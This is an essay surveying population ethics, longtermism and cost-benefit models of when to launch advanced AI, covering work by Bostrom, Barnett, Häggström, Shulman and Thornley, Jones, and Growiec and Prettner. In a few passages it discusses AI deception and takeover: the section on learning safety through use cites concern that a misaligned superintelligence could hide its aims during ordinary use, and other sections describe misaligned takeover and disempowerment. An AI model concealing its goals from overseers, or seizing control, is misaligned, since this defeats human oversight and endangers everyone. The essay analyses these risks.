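# How Population Ethics and Longtermism Change AI Strategy

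## The choice and the moral views that bear on it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will come into existence. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) gives a person deciding whether to have a child and a society setting its policies on procreation as the most obvious cases. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a leading consideration, or the leading one, in important choices made now. Both now figure in arguments about AI strategy, meaning whether companies and governments should speed up, slow down or redirect the development of advanced AI. People alive today would receive the first benefits of such AI and face the first dangers, but a large enough catastrophe would also prevent all later generations from existing.

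### Launching now or waiting

Suppose that a developer or a government has a very capable AI system ready to launch. The system might be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. A successful launch could speed up medicine enormously, but a failed one could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The decision-maker can launch now, or wait while researchers test the system and make it safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He grants that capability may arrive in many small steps, with no single moment of launch, but expects the same trade-off to hold in more complicated cases.

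Waiting has a downside because people keep dying. About 63 million people died in 2025, according to United Nations data in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date. That is roughly 172,600 deaths a day, which Bostrom rounds to 170,000. Most of these people die of age-related and other medical conditions, some of which advanced AI might learn to cure. The daily figure is an upper limit on the deaths a day's delay would cause, because some deaths would happen anyway and new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach most of the world. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a year's delay pushed the cures back by a full year, the delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths.

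In return, waiting may lower the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic model, this risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. Nobody knows the real rate, but if the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, it falls to 18% after one year and about 12% after five.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has acknowledged both sides of this trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but also that an extra year or two for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security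 and alignment (announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whose welfare counts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The main theories rank outcomes differently when the outcomes contain different people, and Greaves, in *Population axiology*, finds a serious objection to each. Several philosophers have proved that no theory can meet certain sets of very plausible conditions, so choosing a theory means deciding which intuition to give up.

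On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, the outcome is no worse on the child's account, because the child never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the idea by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

In the AI debate, the term usually means, more narrowly, that only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom uses it this way, as one of several perspectives. Few people defend this restriction as a complete moral theory. Greaves asks the reader to compare two futures, one blissful and one hellish, with equally large populations made up entirely of people not yet born. If only existing people matter, the two futures are equally good.

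Broader person-affecting views face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) gives the example of Clare, who can conceive a child now, who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now is not worse for the child she would have, since that child would otherwise never exist. The same reasoning applies to large policies. A decision about AI would alter when people meet and have children, and after a few generations it would have changed who is alive. The decision would then have made hardly anyone in the distant future worse off than they would otherwise have been.

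On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, including the welfare of people who exist only because of our choices. Suppose one world contains ten people, each with a welfare of 8, and another contains the same ten plus ten more, all with a welfare of 5. The totals are 80 and 100, so on this view the larger world is better. The best-known objection is that the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any world of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better because its total welfare is higher.

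The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so it favours the smaller world, by 8 to 5. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If that amount is 3, the smaller world wins by 50 to 40. These views still resemble the total view when populations are very large. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) explains that additive theories, which sum a value for each person, support the argument that avoiding early extinction is overwhelmingly important, whereas the average view need not.

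### The asymmetry

Many people believe that there is no duty to create happy people but that there is a duty not to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, or the asymmetry. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, states it in terms of outcomes: other things being equal, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Parfit gives the example of Sam, a possible person whose life would consist of fifty years of suffering. Sam's existence would make the world worse. According to the asymmetry, his existence would not make the world better if he instead had fifty years of happiness.

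Parfit thought this could not be right. If existing can be bad for Sam, even though never existing would not have been better for him, then existing can be good for a happy person in the same way. He allowed only that our reasons against harming people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

Critics have also argued that the asymmetry makes human extinction desirable. Among billions of future people, a few would be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while everyone else's happiness would count for nothing. Mogensen replies with an example in which Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 each does not make things worse, because their lives are worth living. If the two newcomers instead have −1 and 5, the same three people exist and one newcomer gains more than the other loses, so this is plausibly an improvement. It follows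 that the world with Afryea alone is not better than the world with one miserable and one happy newcomer. This reply has the strange implication that something bad plus something neutral need not be bad overall. Mogensen argues that defenders of the asymmetry have independent reasons to accept this.

### Longtermism and pure time preference

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the belief that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that long-run effects are the most important feature of the most important decisions. Suppose a government can either save a thousand lives this year or reduce by one in a million the chance of an event that would prevent a trillion people from ever living. The second option is worth a million future lives in expectation,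 and a longtermist who counts those lives in full will choose it.

Longtermism does not require the total view. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, notes that a wide variety of moral views lead to strong longtermism. For instance, someone who accepts the asymmetry may care most about the distant future because of suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far.

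The total view does not always lead to longtermism, because some people apply a pure time preference, counting welfare for less merely because it comes later. At a yearly rate (ρ) of 3%, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, a year of happy life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same year today, and one a thousand years from now for less than a trillionth. There is also a practical reason to want good things early, which is that one might die before they arrive. Bostrom's models account for that separately, through the death rate.

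### Parfit's thousand-year case

Parfit opened his last paper with a case that divides these views. In it, people discover a way to live for a thousand years, but it leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies.

If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, nothing has gone wrong, since everyone alive got what they chose and no one else ever existed. The total view, if each year of life is equally good, favours having successors whenever history would then last more than a thousand years. If today's 8.2 billion people each live for a thousand years, their lives add up to 8.2 trillion years. A steady population of the same size, with ordinary lifespans and new generations, reaches that total in a thousand years and a thousand times that total in a million years.

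On the average view, the long lives are probably better because each contains much more welfare than an ordinary one, although successors with even better lives could reverse this. Someone who accepts the asymmetry doesn't regard the absence of future happy people as a loss, and may be glad that no miserable people will follow. On the total view, a pure time preference of 3% almost eliminates the difference between the two histories, because they contain the same number of years of life for the first thousand years and everything after that counts for nearly nothing.

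Parfit himself judged that ending history in this way would probably be very much worse, and wrong. His reason was that being caused to exist with a good life benefits a person, and that the long lives would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit the very many people who could follow.

The launch decision has a similar structure to Parfit's case. Bostrom assumes that success would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, and failure could leave no successors. But no living person loses anything in Parfit's case, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone alive. Person-affecting views therefore give strong reasons to avoid such a catastrophe too.

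### Probability, badness and who is affected

Arguments about AI risk often fail to separate how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whom it would be bad for. In a misaligned takeover, people permanently lose control to AI systems whose goals they did not intend. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a version in which the AI keeps humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas, but the future has almost no value. If the survivors lived comfortably, the loss to people alive today might be modest, while the long-run future would lose nearly all its value. A single probability of "doom" does not distinguish between these losses. Bostrom's risk figures refer to extinction, and he adds that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, since it might not kill everyone.

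Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause. Suppose both believe that launching now carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, that waiting a year would cut this to 4.5%, and that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths. Launching now leaves 7.79 billion expected survivors out of 8.2 billion. If they wait, 63 million people die during the year and the expected number of survivors is 7.77 billion. Someone who counts only people now alive should launch. Someone who also counts a trillion good future lives that depend on humanity's survival should wait, because cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves 5 billion of those lives in expectation. If waiting a year cut the risk to 4% instead, both should wait.

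Bostrom's own work shows the same effect. He reports that his 2003 paper, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered existential risk. His 2026 models, which count only existing people, mostly favour modest delays or none. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the new focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom wrote that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

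### The main positions

Five positions account for most of the moral disagreement about AI timing and priorities.

| Position | Whose welfare comes first | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI for people alive today | Existing people | Deaths and illness that earlier AI could prevent |
| Caution for people alive today | Existing people | Losing the lives they already have |
| Survival first | Future generations | Existential catastrophe |
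| A better future beyond survival | Future generations | Bad values, institutions or distributions of power becoming permanent |
| Preventing the worst suffering | Anyone who could suffer, now or later | Suffering risks |

People who hold the same position can still disagree about whether AI successors would be a good replacement for humanity, or whether extinction is worse than permanent rule by a small group. Many are also unsure which position is right and have to decide how much weight to give each.

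## The case for faster AI from the interests of people alive today

The case for faster AI starts from the fact that everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, unless medicine changes radically. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies in his 2026 working paper that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

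### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a safer method or a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the one some opponents of superintelligence draw with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death and gains nothing by surviving.

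Bostrom considers only concerns that most educated people would recognise as ordinary, such as illness, death and quality of life. He leaves out more exotic ones, including the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### The go/no-go model

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding.

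He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If that risk stays constant, the average remaining lifespan is one divided by the risk, or about 1,400 years. Half of all people would die within about 970 years, while some would live for several thousand.

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

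(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people can expect 42 more years on average if the launch goes ahead and 40 if it does not.

The general version uses the mortality hazard, or the chance per year of dying from ordinary causes. Call it m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

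x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of AI catastrophe at which going ahead is still better. Bostrom calculates it for two lifespans and three levels of quality of life.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

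In the lower row, AI adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing remains untreated. The cutoff then drops to a third, unless life also gets better.

In a reply to a reader, Bostrom warned that saying the model makes a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, and it treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. His later models allow for waiting, discounting and diminishing returns, and give more cautious results.

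### Where the 1,400 years come from

When a reader complained that the lifespan figure looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. The cutoff stays high even with much shorter lifespans. It would be 90% if people lived another 400 years and 80% if they lived another 200, but only 11% if AI added just five years. The result therefore depends on whether superintelligence would extend life radically at all. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of giving people another 1,400 years, and they otherwise lived their usual 40, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%.

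Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the long life. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires could get the treatments. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the cutoff for acceptable risk would fall to roughly one in 80,000. Everyone else would bear the risk of the launch without gaining any extra years. Bostrom discusses how interests differ between the old and the young, and between the sick and the healthy, but he treats other questions of distribution, such as whether citizens of the leading country would benefit most, as outside the paper's scope.

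Life extension might also come without superintelligence. If ordinary research had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400-year lives, the average without a launch would be 176 years instead of 40, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 87%. The effect on timing could be larger. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then delay the launch by 50 years and still be less likely to die while waiting than people who wait ten years today.

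Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader found this odd in a paper that models the rate of safety progress in detail. The criticism is fair, since Bostrom says a breakthrough could make the best launch date considerably later. In the discussion after the paper, he said that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

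### A chance that everyone dies, or certain death for most

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the catastrophe risk can also be read as the share of people who would die when superintelligence launches. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as 97% of people certainly dying, because both leave an average of 42 years per person. A reader asked who would accept the second option, in which about 8 billion people die so that 246 million can live for 1,400 years.

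The reader thought most people would find this deal horrible. But the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble even worse, because it will probably leave no one alive to have descendants, whereas the deal's 246 million survivors could repopulate the world.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the two score the same on some measure of outcomes. He also pointed out that the certain deaths would create extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived, which some egalitarians care about. These are reasons to reject the killing and still accept the gamble. They also imply that expected years of life are not all that matters, so a launch could raise life expectancy and still be wrong.

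Another critic argued that, by the same arithmetic, any earlier generation with a 3% chance of 1,400-year lives should have staked its existence on the attempt. If enough generations had done so, humanity would probably have died out long ago. A view that counts only the people alive at the time of each gamble would not treat the absence of everyone born later as a loss.

### Priority for the worse off

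People with more years left have more to lose from a launch. In the go/no-go model, the highest risk of death at which launching still raises life expectancy is 95.7% for someone with 60 years left and 99.4% for someone with eight, so the two hardly disagree. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, these cutoffs would be 25% and 71%.

The conflict is sharper when waiting is an option. Suppose the risk of dying from an AI launch falls from 20% today to about 12% in five years. A frail person with a 10% chance of dying each year has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today, but only a 52% chance of living to see a launch in five years and surviving it. For a healthy young person with a 0.1% chance of dying each year, waiting raises the chance from 80% to 88%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier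 launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours launching AI earlier than giving equal weight to everyone's welfare would, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the sick and elderly among them are less able to wait for a safer launch.

This can change the answer. Suppose the population in the example consists of 400 healthy young people and 100 frail ones. If the launch happens today, an expected 400 of the 500 survive. If it happens in five years, about 403 do, so a neutral count slightly favours waiting. If each frail person counts double, launching today scores 480 and waiting scores 455, which favours launching today.

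Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom points out that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Poor countries therefore have less reason to favor waiting than their youth might suggest. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, though the gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller.

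The argument also depends on how a person's age affects whether they count as worse off. Bostrom describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. If having lived fewer years makes someone worse off, the 10-year-old should get it. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks the two have equal claims, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger because that person has less time left.

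If people with fewer years left count as worse off, the old get priority and the best launch date is earlier. Bostrom expects the same result in rich countries if total lifespan determines who is worse off, because young people there will benefit from decades of medical progress and will probably live longer than people who are now about 80. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where high infant mortality complicates the comparison.

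### The "full cup" view

The argument reverses under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. Most of the 1,400 years then have little value, and people over seventy have little to lose whether the launch is early or late. The young count as the worse-off group because they may never reach seventy, and an early launch could kill them.

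For example, suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live for 37 of the 40 years before turning seventy. If years after seventy count for nothing, a successful launch can add at most three years, so the cutoff is no higher than 7.5%. The full cup view therefore supports much more caution, but Bostrom notes that the hope of a better life would still count in favour of launching. If AI also made life twice as good, the cutoff could be as high as 54%.

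Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that many people see little appeal in a longer old age because it now brings illness, loneliness and failing abilities. A 90-year-old with the health of a 20-year-old, whose friends and family were also alive and well, might feel very differently. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which over two-thirds would give up at most a month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made medical decisions for these patients underestimated how reluctant they were to make that trade.

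The study is good evidence that years after eighty matter a great deal to the people living them, even in poor health. It provides less evidence about the value of a four-hundredth year, and it doesn't rule out the idea that young people have a special claim to reach seventy.

### What else living people want

Concern for people alive today can include more than how long and how well they live. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the paper that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

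Bostrom had already considered concern for relatives. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world by giving better explanations, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

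That is a large omission, because living people themselves have this wish. One reader reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an AI risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal launch date moved from eight months to eleven years away. People who made this sacrifice could still expect to live another 1,000 years.

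A supporter of the paper doubted that most people care much about the distant future, since they are having fewer children. The supporter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked about human extinction in the most straightforward way did not regard it as uniquely bad. But people can think extinction is very bad without thinking it is uniquely bad. In the rerun, even modest concern for future generations was enough to delay the launch by a decade.

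Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, also criticises Bostrom for measuring well-being and mostly ignoring preferences. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. He regards it as paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he will not accept that paternalism when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

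Häggström also thinks a launch would need people's consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the process that decides the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

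Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom argues for speed and can then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Bostrom told other critics that he neither considers the person-affecting stance correct nor endorses it all things considered. He sees it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one of several moral theories given weight in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to study one element at a time. The paper itself says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

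This answers the charge that Bostrom is recommending a reckless launch, but the paper's wording makes that misunderstanding easy. Bostrom states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. He also calls it "clear" in the PDF that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but wrote "plausible" in the version he posted online. He granted that Kulveit was probably right to expect people to quote the paper loosely to support acceleration.

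### Barnett's case for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) endorses faster AI because he expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He focuses on these effects because he thinks only short-term consequences can be predicted reliably. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he gives little weight to claims about what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He also argues that AI successors could carry on civilisation if humanity died out. One reader objected that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms while assuming the benefits are guaranteed.

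Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. A simple count of lives supports both judgements. In a population of 8.2 billion, lowering the risk by ten points would prevent 820 million expected deaths, while about 63 million people die in a year from all causes. Lowering it by one point would prevent 82 million expected deaths, while about 630 million people would die in ten years at the 2025 rate. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would result in nearly a billion deaths, which looks too high, but even if AI could prevent only half of the 630 million deaths, the delay would result in far more deaths than it prevented.

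Most real proposals would probably fall between his two examples. By the same count, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, or 0.4 points if AI would prevent half of all deaths. Barnett considers the risk of extinction from AI very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.3% would reject even a year's delay, because eliminating the whole risk would not make up for it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects a year of safety work to remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, because the risk would fall by two points.

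Barnett also argues that the dangers and benefits of AI come from the same abilities. In Yudkowsky's extinction scenario, AI systems quickly develop advanced nanotechnology, which Barnett says could just as easily cure ageing. A reader objected to "just as easily" because curing ageing is a specific goal, while in Yudkowsky's argument almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale could destroy humanity as a side effect. The same abilities may make both outcomes possible without making them equally likely.

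Another reader suggested speeding up tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, while slowing down general-purpose systems. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents, which can do many kinds of human work, to improve health far more than specialised tools, but he thinks their usefulness also makes them risky. If he is right, it may not be possible to extend lives greatly without accepting that risk.

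But if cures depend on so much besides intelligence, they may also arrive slowly. A third reader estimated that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval, so sufficiently capable AI in 2030 would have little effect on the drugs people take until the early 2040s. Launching a year later could still push every cure back by a year. But because of the lag, many of the old and sick people with the most to gain from an early launch would die before the treatments reached them.

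### Learning safety through use

Barnett doubts that delay would make AI much safer, because he thinks technologies become safe mainly through use. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as many people used them and engineers or doctors fixed the problems that emerged. A pause would interrupt this process. He observes that language models have become better at doing what users want and at following safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is faked.

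Learning through use can prevent an AI disaster that kills everyone only if smaller failures give enough warning first. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and manufacturers can change the design, but nobody would survive such a disaster to do the same. Häggström, writing about Amodei's views, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims. He says a growing body of research, some of it by Anthropic, suggests that current systems are beginning to develop this awareness. If he is right, good behaviour in everyday use is weaker evidence of safety than Barnett supposes.

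Barnett also rejects a general rule of caution about enormous change. He sees no reason to think that humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly, and he points out that governments can enforce caution only by restricting people's freedom. He prefers a presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate. That presumption is much easier to defend when innovators risk mainly their own money or safety than when they endanger people who have had no say, which is Häggström's point about consent.

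Even if AI becomes safer through use, that doesn't mean development should go faster. One of Barnett's readers noted that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to very rapid change. A slower pace would give them more time to find and fix the problems in each system before the next one arrived.

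## The case for caution from the interests of people alive today

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone now alive, so people who care only about the present population also have reason to spend heavily on preventing one. Economists estimate how much to spend using the value of a statistical life, which governments apply to road safety and pollution.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

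Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by looking at what people do, such as how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and how much people spend on smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

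Even if we count only people alive today, small reductions in a risk that everyone shares are worth very large sums. Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person.

The method doesn't work for large risks. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million people would be worth $3,400 trillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year.

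### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Most of their risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that over the next hundred years there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

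If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

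They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They consider this a modest claim because, out of a thousand possible worlds that fit our evidence about our own, the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one.

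Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so even if later generations count for nothing, the benefit is $517 billion and the package still passes the test.

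These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. If we use that figure, value each life at $11.8 million and apply a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious estimates, the benefits to Americans alive today would justify that $10 billion if it reduced the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. This strongly supports spending billions on AI safety, but it does not show that spending trillions would be worthwhile.

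### Whether longtermism adds much

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify these measures. They say voters would reject a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an immense moral loss, because it could require governments to build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to leave risky fields, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost.

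Shulman and Thornley claim that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. One reason is that many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also cheap ways to save lives now. Another is that safety measures overlap, so each additional measure removes less risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one added would remove only a quarter of a point.

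This is plausible for pandemics, where most useful measures cost only money. It is less convincing for AI if the most effective measure is a long delay. Shulman and Thornley themselves list missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation. A year's delay that a longtermist would accept might therefore fail a cost-benefit test limited to living people, and the resulting policies could leave very different levels of risk.

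### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

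In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then faces a single chance that everyone dies. Without any spending on safety, that chance is 1%. Money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If n is the number of years' worth of GDP that society spends, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ

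Jones finds that if future generations count for nothing, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

Since most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. These simulations also ignored future generations, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

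These percentages look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. With the full cost included, the first dollar of spending in the main case would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

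The argument holds again if the risk is higher. At an initial risk of 5%, with everything else the same, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety. More generally, spending 1% of one year's GDP costs about $850 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by more than about 1 in 12,000. Whether large budgets are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce that risk.

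### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that the economy would grow extremely fast only if AI also took over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow growth. They therefore use "takeover" for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

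Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which were right at first later go wrong without the AI correcting them (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If each of the four is 50%, the result is about 19%. An AI could cause a disaster without being hostile, for instance by pursuing a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. It could also stop working after people had come to depend on it.

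Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner acting for humanity as a whole would give up every year, forever, to make a risky future safe. When they assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner would give up about 70% or more in every case they compute to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With 30% economic growth and a pure time preference of 3%, the figure is 87.5%.

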